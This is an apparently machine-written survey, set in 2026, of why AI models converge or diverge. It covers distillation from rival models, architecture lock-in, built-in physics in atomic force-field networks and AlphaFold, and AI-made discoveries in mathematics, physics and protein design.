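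Shared data wouldn't make models identical, however. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) points out that, in theory, models that fitted the same text perfectly would all give the same probabilities. The study compared training runs that differed only in their random start. The runs became more alike in predicting frequent words, but on other words they could end up further apart than they began. So overlapping web data better explains why models agree on common material than why they agree on rare material.

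### Training on rivals' outputs

Distillation can transfer habits and abilities directly from one developer's model to another's. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a commentary published by Fudan University on the American government's response to distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* lists over 13 million for MiniMax and over 3.4 million for Moonshot AI, which leaves very few for DeepSeek. The two larger collections targeted coding and tool use, where Claude is relatively strong. If training on these exchanges worked, it would have improved the companies' models overall and made their strengths and weaknesses more like Claude's.

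If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, then 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, about half a percent of the text Olmo 3 trained on. That is little for pretraining, but a small amount of well-chosen text can matter a lot. The second stage of the mid-training that helped Llama catch up with Qwen used fewer tokens, 20 billion.

Observers disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. In July 2026, Anthropic said unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals catch up rapidly, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Anthropic competes with these companies and was asking for tighter export controls, so it isn't a neutral source. Interconnects expected distillation to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model but described much broader use of it by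 the other two companies.

Later evidence shows that the practice is widespread but doesn't establish how much it contributes. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Chinese developers also have far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

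Something must partly make up for that difference, but it needn't be distillation. In a December post about slowing AI development, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also list Chinese talent and data, smuggled chips, and training environments bought from American suppliers. Measuring distillation's contribution would require training the same model with and without the American outputs.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have, in turn, built products on Chinese open models. A developer can also train on a rival's outputs by accident, because the web now contains so much chatbot text.

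### Copied designs and common tests

Open releases let developers copy an architecture, and sometimes the trained parameters too. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* gives a second-hand account in which DeepSeek supplies a strong open base model and other Chinese companies add their own post-training. Models made this way would share pretraining as well as design, so we could learn little about architecture from their resemblance.

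Goel and colleagues tried to separate the effect of architecture by comparing a Mamba model and a transformer from the same developer with a similarly accurate Llama transformer. The table shows their corrected similarity scores:

| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-following versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
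| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

They suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and later training. That fits the results for the base models, where the two Falcon models are the most similar pair. But among the instruction-following models, the two transformers resemble each other more than the two Falcon models do. In both columns, Mamba is also less similar to Llama than the Falcon transformer is, and the results with a Mistral transformer follow the same pattern. So architecture seems to affect errors somewhat here, although one Mamba model is too few to be sure.

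Common benchmarks can also make profiles more alike, as in Raman and colleagues' model of competing developers, though there is little direct evidence of this. Using AI models as judges can have the same effect. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher grades to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A developer that uses such grades to select or train models will tend to reproduce the judge's mistakes.

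### How a whole field can settle on one design

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, a 1989 paper by the economist W. Brian Arthur, explains how a market can settle on one technology partly by accident when technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them. Suppose buyers arrive in random order. Half value technology A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value them the other way around. Each purchase of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for all later buyers.

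At first, each buyer chooses their favourite. But once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, its extra value outweighs the preference for B, and from then on everyone chooses A. Chance will eventually put one technology that far ahead. The order of the early buyers decides which one, so finding only A in use later doesn't show that A was better, or that B would have developed into something similar. If B would have improved faster with use, the market may have settled on the worse technology.

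AI architectures have increasing returns. As more developers use transformers, the software and training methods for them improve, and chipmakers have more reason to design for them. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that specialized chips make it increasingly expensive to try anything else.

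Suppose a new design needs half as much computation as a transformer to reach the same loss, but existing chips run it at a quarter of the speed. Training it takes twice as long, so developers will probably reject it, even though it would train in half the time on chips that ran both designs equally fast. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing one token after another, could be rejected for this reason.

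The history of recurrent networks fits this argument. The old LSTM had to process its training text one token at a time, which wastes chips designed to do many calculations at once. Mamba and xLSTM, which made recurrent networks competitive again, avoid this problem. Even so, when MiniMax went back to full attention, it described immature software as one of the problems.

The rarity of rivals to the transformer doesn't show that other architectures would have developed the same abilities. Most comparisons cover designs that suit the same chips, and the designs that might differ most may never have been trained at large scale. Restrictions on chip exports could lead to more varied designs if Chinese developers begin to design models for different hardware, although training on the outputs of American models would still make their models more like the American ones.

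## In models built for science, does built-in physical knowledge keep its advantage?

The evidence is mixed for models that predict the energies and forces of atoms. In controlled comparisons, networks with built-in geometry have performed better than networks that had to learn it, given the same number of operations, and in one study their advantage grew with scale. But a billion-parameter transformer with almost no built-in physics has performed nearly as well as a specialized network trained with about the same amount of computation.

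### Predicting the forces on atoms

Chemists simulate a molecule by calculating the force on every atom, moving each atom slightly and repeating this many thousands of times. Quantum mechanics gives accurate forces, but even the usual approximation, density functional theory, can take minutes or hours for one arrangement of atoms. Sargsyan and Hsu (2026), in *Position*, estimate that a neural network trained on such calculations can give a similar answer in milliseconds.

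The network receives each atom's element and position. It predicts the total energy E and the force on each atom i, which is

F_i = −∂E/∂x_i

where x_i is the atom's position. The force points in the direction in which moving the atom lowers the energy fastest.

This task allows cleaner comparisons than text does because researchers can train rival designs on the same millions of calculations, and they know part of the right answer in advance. For example, they know that a molecule's energy doesn't depend on which way it faces. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing debate over whether to build such facts into a network or let it learn them. People who favour learning cite Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". Their opponents reply that the symmetries of physics are true, whereas the built-in knowledge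 in Sutton's examples was mostly rules of thumb.

### What rotational equivariance guarantees

Suppose a molecule has one atom at (0, 0) and another at (1, 0), and the stretched bond between them pulls the second atom back with a force of (−2, 0). If the molecule makes a quarter turn anticlockwise, the second atom is at (0, 1) and the force on it has to be (0, −2). The energy has to stay the same. A network f is equivariant if

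f(Rx) = R·f(x)

for every rotation R and every input x, whatever values its parameters have. An equivariant network that has learned the force in one orientation therefore gives the correct force in all the others.

Ordinary networks don't have this property. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) shows this with a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The function leaves the arrow (1, 1) unchanged. If the arrow is first given a half turn, it becomes (−1, −1) and the function outputs (0, 0), whereas rotating the original output would give (−1, −1).

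An equivariant network uses only operations that avoid this problem. For example, it can calculate a weight from the distance between two atoms and multiply the arrow from one to the other by that weight. Turning the molecule turns the arrow but doesn't change the distance, so the result turns with the molecule. The alternative, data augmentation, is to train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of each example. The network then learns the symmetry approximately, with no guarantee that it will hold for molecules unlike those in the training data.

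### A roughly constant advantage

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on colliding objects instead of atoms. One network was an ordinary transformer, and the other was an equivariant transformer that was otherwise very similar. Each received two successive snapshots of 3 to 10 rigid objects and predicted the next snapshot.

With compute budgets between 10^16 and 10^19 operations, the equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the ordinary one. Their scaling exponents were 0.236 and 0.268, respectively, with overlapping 95% intervals. So the results are compatible with a better coefficient and the same exponent, as with most refinements to language models.

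Because of the difference in the coefficient, the ordinary transformer needs much more computation to match an equivariant one. On the fitted curves, it needs about 21 times as many operations when the equivariant model is trained with 10^16 operations, and about 9 times as many at 10^19. The uncertainty in the exponents is large enough to explain this fall, so the multiplier may not be shrinking.

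However, comparing models by operation count favours the equivariant design, because its many small operations run inefficiently on current chips. Brehmer and colleagues found that training times could differ by up to a factor of ten between models with the same nominal operation count. A difference that large would cancel most of the advantage, at least until faster software is available.

They also tested whether the advantage came from a shortage of data. When both networks trained for thousands of passes over a small dataset, data augmentation made the ordinary transformer as good as the equivariant one. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer still performed better. So equivariance can save computation even when data is plentiful.

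### An advantage that grew

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, got a different result with atoms. They trained four designs on 34 million examples from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a large public collection of quantum calculations, and each model saw each example once. In all four designs, every atom repeatedly collects "messages" from nearby atoms and uses them to update its own list of numbers. The designs differ in what a message can contain:

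- The unconstrained network uses the raw arrow between two atoms and can mix its coordinates freely, so it has to learn rotational symmetry.
- EGNN calculates its messages from distances and uses them to update arrows, as in the example above.
- GemNet-OC uses distances and angles involving up to four atoms at once.
- eSEN stores features that describe detailed directional patterns around each atom, and combines them in ways that respect rotation.

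The fitted exponents rose from each design to the next, whether the limit was the number of parameters, the amount of data or the total computation:

| Design | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Exponent for computation | Increase in computation that halves the loss | Parameters in largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 | 132 times | 79 million |
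| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 55 times | 63 million |
| GemNet-OC | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 15 times | 8.3 million |
| eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 | 5.6 times | 3.7 million |

These differences are much larger than the one between the old LSTM and the transformer. On the fitted curves, the unconstrained network needs 33 times as much computation as eSEN to reach a loss of 0.5, and about 90 times as much to reach 0.4. Of the two best designs, GemNet-OC has the lower loss up to about 10^16 operations and eSEN has the lower loss after that, so GemNet-OC would have wrongly looked like the better design in a smaller experiment.

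Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical chips, because equivariant networks use chips less efficiently. The designs with more built-in geometry still improved faster. Slower operations can cancel a constant advantage, as they might in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment, but a growing advantage eventually outweighs the slowdown.

Penalizing the unconstrained network for inconsistent predictions on rotated copies didn't change its scaling exponent for computation, and it made each training step take six times as much computation. Averaging the trained network's predictions over several rotations didn't change the exponent either. It helped slightly, but the improvement leveled off as the number of rotations rose to 32 or more. When the network was trained on only 1% of the data, repeated 100 times, augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the original curve, but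 the gap to eSEN kept growing.

### Is symmetry the cause?

Rotational symmetry can't explain all of this, because EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation exactly, yet their exponents for computation range from 0.173 to 0.403. They differ in how much geometry one step can use. GemNet-OC's stored features are simpler than EGNN's, but each of its messages can depend on four atoms instead of two, and it improved faster. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also varied the detail of the directional features within eSEN, and the more detailed version had the better exponent.

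The theory of Bahri and colleagues doesn't predict such large differences either. It gives an exponent of 4/d, where d is the number of independent ways the inputs vary. An average molecule in this dataset has 27 atoms and therefore 81 coordinates. Building in rotation removes three dimensions, which would raise the exponent by about 4%. Real molecules don't vary freely in all 81 ways, so the effect could be larger. Even so, three designs that remove the same three dimensions should share an exponent, but their exponents differ. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say the field needs a new theory to explain their result.

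Part of the explanation may be that the unconstrained network learned poorly in general. It got worse with more layers, so the researchers gave it only five, while EGNN and eSEN had 12. Brehmer and colleagues' two transformers were much more alike, and their exponents were about the same.

The experiments were also small. Every model had to fit in the 40 gigabytes of memory on one chip, which limited eSEN to 3.7 million parameters. The researchers tuned most designs at about a million parameters and took eSEN's settings from earlier work. They also assumed the loss could fall to zero. If its minimum is above zero, the steep curves would flatten at larger scales.

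The main comparison didn't include a transformer. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried one that received the coordinates directly, but it stopped improving early in training. That could mean a general-purpose transformer can't learn this task, or that it needs a better training recipe.

### A transformer with almost no built-in physics

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, found that the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 works with very few changes. The model has no built-in rotational symmetry and no list of which atoms are neighbours, so every atom can attend to every other.

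Their model first learns to predict the next token in a molecule's description, much as a language model does, with positions, energies and forces rounded into bins. It then trains to predict exact energies and forces. It receives exact coordinates as well as rounded ones, which reduced the force error after five passes through a smaller dataset from about 200 to 60 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ten-billionth of a metre). The researchers also rotated the training examples, used large batches, and restarted with a lower learning rate whenever training became unstable. The earlier transformer therefore probably failed at least partly because of its training recipe.

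The largest model had a billion parameters. Kreiman and colleagues compared it with a version of eSEN that had 6 million parameters, using the same 4 million training examples and roughly 10^20 operations for each. They tested both on molecules with compositions that weren't in the training data:

| Measure | eSEN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Average energy error (meV) | 129.8 | 118.0 |
| Average force error (meV/Å) | 13.0 | 18.4 |
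| Time to process 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 26.3 | 17.2 |
| Training speed (atoms per second) | 32,000 | 42,000 |

The transformer was better on energy and speed, but its force error was 41% higher. That is a serious weakness in a model for simulations, because the forces determine how the atoms move. In short simulations of ten molecules, the transformer still matched the distances between atoms from UMA, a larger model, more closely than either of two eSEN models did. UMA uses the same basic design as eSEN, so using it as the reference shouldn't have favoured the transformer. But ten molecules are a small sample, and a simulation can get typical distances right while getting rare events such as reactions wrong.

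Physics also requires an isolated molecule to conserve energy. A network that predicts forces directly can break this rule, because its forces may not match any energy function. Kreiman and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their transformer to calculate forces from its predicted energy. It then conserved energy in simulations of five molecules, although this stage of training was less stable.

### What the transformer learned

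The transformer seems to have learned some of the knowledge that specialists usually build in. In its early layers, attention between two atoms a distance r apart fell roughly as 1/r², as electrostatic force does. In later layers it fell roughly as 1/r, as electrostatic energy does. Attention also dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers of specialized networks usually cut off message passing.

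Similar curves could be a coincidence, so Kreiman and colleagues trained separate transformers on three invented laws, in which the energy between two atoms fell as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴. When the law was steeper, attention also fell more steeply with distance. The match was poor with small models and little data, but improved as both grew. This is better evidence than the similar curves alone that the network learns how strongly distance matters, although attention scores are only one part of how it calculates an energy.

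It also learned rotational symmetry fairly well. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with the correctly rotated forces. For a single force, 0.99 corresponds to an error of about 8 degrees, which is much weaker than a guarantee of exact symmetry.

### Do the findings conflict?

The transformer's budget was about 200 times the largest that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used for their unconstrained network. If their fitted curves continued that far, eSEN's loss would be about 25 times lower than the unconstrained network's. Kreiman and colleagues found no gap close to this size between eSEN and the transformer.

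But both results can be right. The transformer may simply improve faster than the unconstrained message-passing network. The comparison may also have put eSEN at a disadvantage. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that model size and data should grow together, and this eSEN had less than twice as many parameters as their largest one. Kreiman and colleagues gave both models the same amount of computation, but they didn't look for the eSEN model that would use it best. They showed that their transformer improves predictably with size, but they compared it with eSEN at only one budget, so we can't tell which would gain more from further scaling.

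Reviews from 2026 don't settle the question. Sargsyan and Hsu cite evidence that equivariant networks do dramatically better than simpler symmetric ones with the same number of parameters. Creed and colleagues report that the advantage often disappears after researchers allow for the parameters that equivariance adds. Parameter counts are a bad basis for this comparison because equivariant networks use each parameter many more times. In training, Brehmer and colleagues' equivariant transformer performed about 61 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for the ordinary transformer. Creed and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether built-in physics helps at extreme scale.

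The answer may depend on which physical knowledge is built in. Rotational symmetry is exact for an isolated molecule, so building it in rules out no correct answers, although the specialized operations may be slow or limit what the network can easily calculate. The assumption that atoms affect only their neighbours is an approximation, and according to Creed and colleagues, models that use it can describe a liquid accurately but fail on its vapour, where forces between distant molecules matter more. If the network passes messages only one step between atoms, no amount of data can make its prediction for an atom depend on anything beyond that atom's neighbours. Sutton's pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps a system at first and later limits it, therefore seems more likely for short-range designs than for rotational symmetry.

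A model can also have exact symmetry without specialized layers. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe canonicalization, which rotates each molecule to a standard orientation, runs an ordinary network on it and rotates the predicted forces back. But a tiny change to a nearly symmetrical molecule can flip the standard orientation and make the prediction jump. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left such methods out of their study. Training the same transformer with and without canonicalization, at several budgets, would show how much the symmetry itself helps.

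### AlphaFold's change of design

In a well-known case, developers removed built-in geometry from protein structure prediction. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in 2021. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. The model's final stage treats each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, and uses a form of attention that gives the same result however the whole protein is rotated. Sargsyan and Hsu say AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters and describe its accuracy as comparable to that of experiments.

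In 2024, AlphaFold 3 replaced that stage with a diffusion model, which starts from random atomic positions and gradually refines them. The diffusion model works on raw coordinates and has no built-in rotational symmetry. According to Brehmer and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit from equivariance and used data augmentation instead.

This fits Brehmer and colleagues' finding that data augmentation can close the gap when a network sees the same examples many times. It might otherwise seem surprising, because built-in knowledge should help most when data is scarce, and there are few known protein structures compared with the data used to train a language model.

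AlphaFold 3 is weaker evidence against built-in knowledge in general. It also handles DNA and small molecules and generates structures by a different method, so the comparison with AlphaFold 2 isn't controlled. Its developers removed one kind of built-in geometry but kept the specialized layers that relate pairs of amino acids to each other through a third.

### Do models of matter become alike?

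If accurate models of atoms come to represent matter in the same way, their designs might become less important as they improve. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this similarity by comparing the last hidden layers of 59 models. Some models took three-dimensional coordinates as input, and others took chemical formulas written as strings, protein sequences or ordinary language. The main measure was a form of the alignment scores used for language and vision models, restricted to inputs that are close together.

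Among models that predict energies of materials, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best model, UMA Medium. Models that read molecules as strings also resembled models that use atomic coordinates, more closely than language models have been found to resemble vision models. However, the small molecules in this test have little structure that a string leaves out.

Some of the trend with accuracy is expected, because each model calculates its answer from its last hidden layer. Two models that predict the same energies must therefore both have information about energy in that layer. The trend doesn't show that they got that information in the same way.

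On familiar materials, training data affected how similar models were to each other more than architecture did. For example, eSEN models trained on the materials dataset OMat24 resembled OMat24-trained models with a different architecture, EquiformerV2, more than they resembled eSEN models trained on another dataset. The choice of data can also affect accuracy. Creed and colleagues describe a carefully selected set of 400,000 structures, and models trained on it did as well as, or better than, models trained on a set 250 times larger.

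Training can also partly make up for missing built-in symmetry. The Orb models have no built-in rotational equivariance, but some versions are trained with a penalty that encourages it. Edamadaka and colleagues found that these versions had representations much like those of equivariant networks, while versions without the penalty didn't. The versions with the penalty also calculate forces from the energy, so the penalty may not be the only cause. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that their own penalty didn't improve the exponent for computation. They also tried one similar to Orb's but couldn't get training to work reliably, so it isn't known whether Orb's method would change the exponent.

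Edamadaka and colleagues also tested the models on molecules from OMol25, which are very different from the materials that most of the models had trained on. Nearly all of them predicted badly. Their representations contained almost the same information as one another, but that information left out much of what the task required. Similarity between models is therefore a poor sign of accuracy on new kinds of matter, where they can share the same gaps. The models also grouped by architecture instead of by training data, the reverse of the pattern on familiar structures, so two designs that look interchangeable on known materials may behave differently on the unfamiliar ones that a search for new materials would explore.

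## Which systems have made scientific discoveries, and did their design predict it?

General-purpose language models made most of AI's major discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026. In chemistry and biology, specialized systems still do some of the work, often together with a language model. Architecture would have been a poor predictor of which systems made these discoveries, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their leading models, and general and specialized systems have each won on some problems in direct comparisons.

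### Competition mathematics

The best AI system for competition mathematics in 2024 was a specialist. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose proofs Lean could check. People first had to translate each competition problem into Lean, and a separate system handled geometry. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better with language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. These are the scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

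| Year | System | Type | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialized provers | 28 |
| 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | General language models | 35 each |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 from RedNote (Xiaohongshu) | Language model | 42 |
| 2026 | Huawei's Xiaoyi agent | Agent tuned for competitions | 42 |

RedNote's model, which earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, is the lightest of three in its family, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), so a perfect score didn't require the company's largest model. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) describes Huawei's entry as a system optimized for contests, with tools for symbolic calculation and drawing geometric figures. Each article credits the company it covers with the first perfect score,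 while *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (ABC Color, 2026), an AFP story, credits both.

General models overtook the specialist within a year, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the problems change every year and the later systems were newer in every respect. A language model and a contest agent now both have full marks, so Olympiad scores can't show which approach is better.

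AlphaProof, a specialist system, wrote its proofs in Lean, and its main advantage was that a computer could check them. General language models now write Lean too, and many of the research results of 2026 came with Lean proofs.

### Research mathematics and computing

Language models dominate the research record as well. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, define an agent as a language model plus software that gives it tools. They report that such agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, mentions an internal OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in areas as varied as quantum games, lattices and group theory.

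OpenAI also found the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω operations, and the method taught in schools has ω = 3. Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* how OpenAI proved on October 6 that 9/4 is enough and on November 24 that nothing lower is possible. He recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the answer was 2. That opinion presumably appeared many times in the models' training data, so shared training data doesn't always lead to shared conclusions, at least when a proof can settle the question.

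In October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. In November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal Claude model had found. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

People contributed very different amounts to these discoveries. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Alpöge, who proved the hypothesis with Claude, guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. By contrast, three computer scientists who published a faster algorithm for minimum spanning trees (the shortest way to connect all the points in a network) say OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas. They then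 checked and simplified its work.

### Crediting one part of a system

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows how hard it is to say which part of a system made a discovery. It concerns polynomials of degree d that take many yes-or-no variables and have values between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is roughly how much the polynomial's value changes when that variable flips. The conjecture is that unless the polynomial is nearly constant, at least one variable has an influence of at least some fixed power of 1/d.

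This matters because a quantum algorithm that reads its input T times accepts with a probability given by such a polynomial, of degree at most 2T. If an influential variable always exists, an ordinary computer can read it, substitute its value and look for the next one. Once the remaining polynomial is nearly constant, the computer can estimate how likely the quantum algorithm is to accept. In that case, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than ordinary computers.

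The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a bound of about 1/d⁶. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits PSI's own research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model. According to 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), the system produced a complete proof on the third day of its run and then improved it twice. The article adds that PSI didn't name the model.

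In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he doesn't know what role PSI's software played compared with the model. To find out, someone would have to run the same model without the software, and the software with other models.

He was also surprised that OpenAI's large October release didn't include the conjecture, since he assumed the company had tried it. Anthropic's model may have been better at this kind of problem, PSI's software may have made the difference, or OpenAI may have used less computation on the conjecture.

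### Two proofs on the same day

Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on November 23 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP conjecture. This means that circuits of additions and multiplications cannot compute the permanent of a general n-by-n matrix if their size grows only as a polynomial in n. The permanent is calculated like the determinant but without any minus signs.

Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds on circuit size:

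- Anthropic: exp(c·(log n)^(4/3))
- OpenAI: exp(c·(log n)^(5/4))

Here c is a positive constant that can differ between the two bounds. Anthropic's bound grows faster, so its theorem is stronger. Aaronson's first impression was that the techniques were similar. Both proofs compress the circuit in some way and then use diagonalization, an old method of constructing an object that differs from everything on a list. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research program that aimed directly at a question these proofs answer. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the releases came about four hours apart and that the proofs share some ideas but differ at some key steps.

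A similar coincidence had happened before. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that on October 26, both companies announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow the best algorithm for a standard logic problem must be.

The two pairs of results suggest that rival systems have reached a similar level in this field and may find similar approaches. The different bounds also make it unlikely that OpenAI simply reworked Anthropic's paper in four hours. But the models could have found similar approaches because they learned from the same mathematical literature, or because the problem has only one approach that is easy to find. The timing is even weaker evidence, because PSI told Aaronson about its proof several weeks before announcing it, and a company can hold a finished result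 until a rival publishes.

### Theoretical physics

In physics, too, general-purpose models have replaced some specialized ones. Researchers previously trained small transformers from scratch to do symbolic calculations in quantum field theory, or fine-tuned language models for particular tasks. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested general-purpose models on 75 problems in the field and found that they could already solve hard ones.

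Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from experts across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert a day or less. They ran five agents once on each problem with web access and once without:

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without | Cost per problem with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
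| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at standard rates |

GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the experts found errors in their own solutions, and its answers turned out to be right.

With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved every problem except one, which no other agent solved either. Its solutions therefore had to include every problem the other agents solved, so this overlap is not evidence that the models differ only in level. The test is too easy to show whether the best model has a distinctive profile.

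The weaker models sometimes failed in the same way. One problem was set in four dimensions but resembled a published five-dimensional calculation, and both Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas. Other failures look more like bad luck. Claude Opus 5.5 solved one problem without web access but hit its output limit on the same problem with web access.

Models can differ much more in accuracy when a problem departs from published work. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 63 problems that reproduce published results and 43 that change the theoretical conditions. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 68% on the first set and from 19% to 74% on the second, where the models worked without tools. Testing only on known results would have missed most of the difference between the best and worst models.

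When Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper, agents working alone could calculate well but hadn't made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in physics research. Someone must first choose a theory, ask a good question about it and turn it into a calculation. In their experience, agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting and at switching to an easier related problem when stuck. Chandra and colleagues didn't measure this, but it fits the contrast with mathematics, where many famous problems already have exact statements.

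### Discoveries that need experiments

A model that almost always fails can still make a mathematical discovery if somebody pays for enough attempts. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is practical when a computer can recognize a correct proof. Checking is much slower and more expensive in the laboratory sciences, and the approach is impractical when every attempt needs a clinical trial.

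Protein design falls in between, because a laboratory can test many candidates at once. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a summary of a report in *Nature*. At that rate, 20 independent designs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one that binds.

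The language model took over some of the planning, while specialized models did work they had been built for, helping to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose the candidates. This was therefore not a case of a generalist outperforming specialists. Specialized networks such as AlphaFold also remain standard tools.

Medicine's record is even further behind the technology. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. Insilico had designed the drug with its own specialized AI software before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if the trial goes well. If a language model designed an equally good drug today, that drug might not be approved until the 2030s. Specialized systems may therefore look stronger in medicine partly because their discoveries have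 had more time to reach patients.

### Generalists and specialists on the same projects

The Scientific Discovery Evaluation avoids this delay by using simulations. In Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, language models worked on eight projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. A model proposed candidates, a program scored them, and the model used the scores to propose better ones. Song and colleagues compared several of the results with those of specialized methods:

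| Project | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding equations that describe data | Language models did much better than PySR, a specialized program |
| Designing new crystals | The best language models beat many diffusion models |
| Planning the steps to make a molecule | Language models failed to beat traditional planning software |
| Solving a physics model of interacting magnets | Most failed to beat an evolutionary algorithm, but DeepSeek-R1 succeeded |

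Surprisingly, language models produced stable new crystals even though their architecture has no built-in handling of three-dimensional rotation, which might seem important for arranging atoms. In planning chemical syntheses, the language models often proposed invalid molecules or reactions, a mistake that software with strict chemical rules can avoid.

None of this isolates the effect of design, because the language models also used outside programs to score their candidates, which made the combined systems partly specialized.

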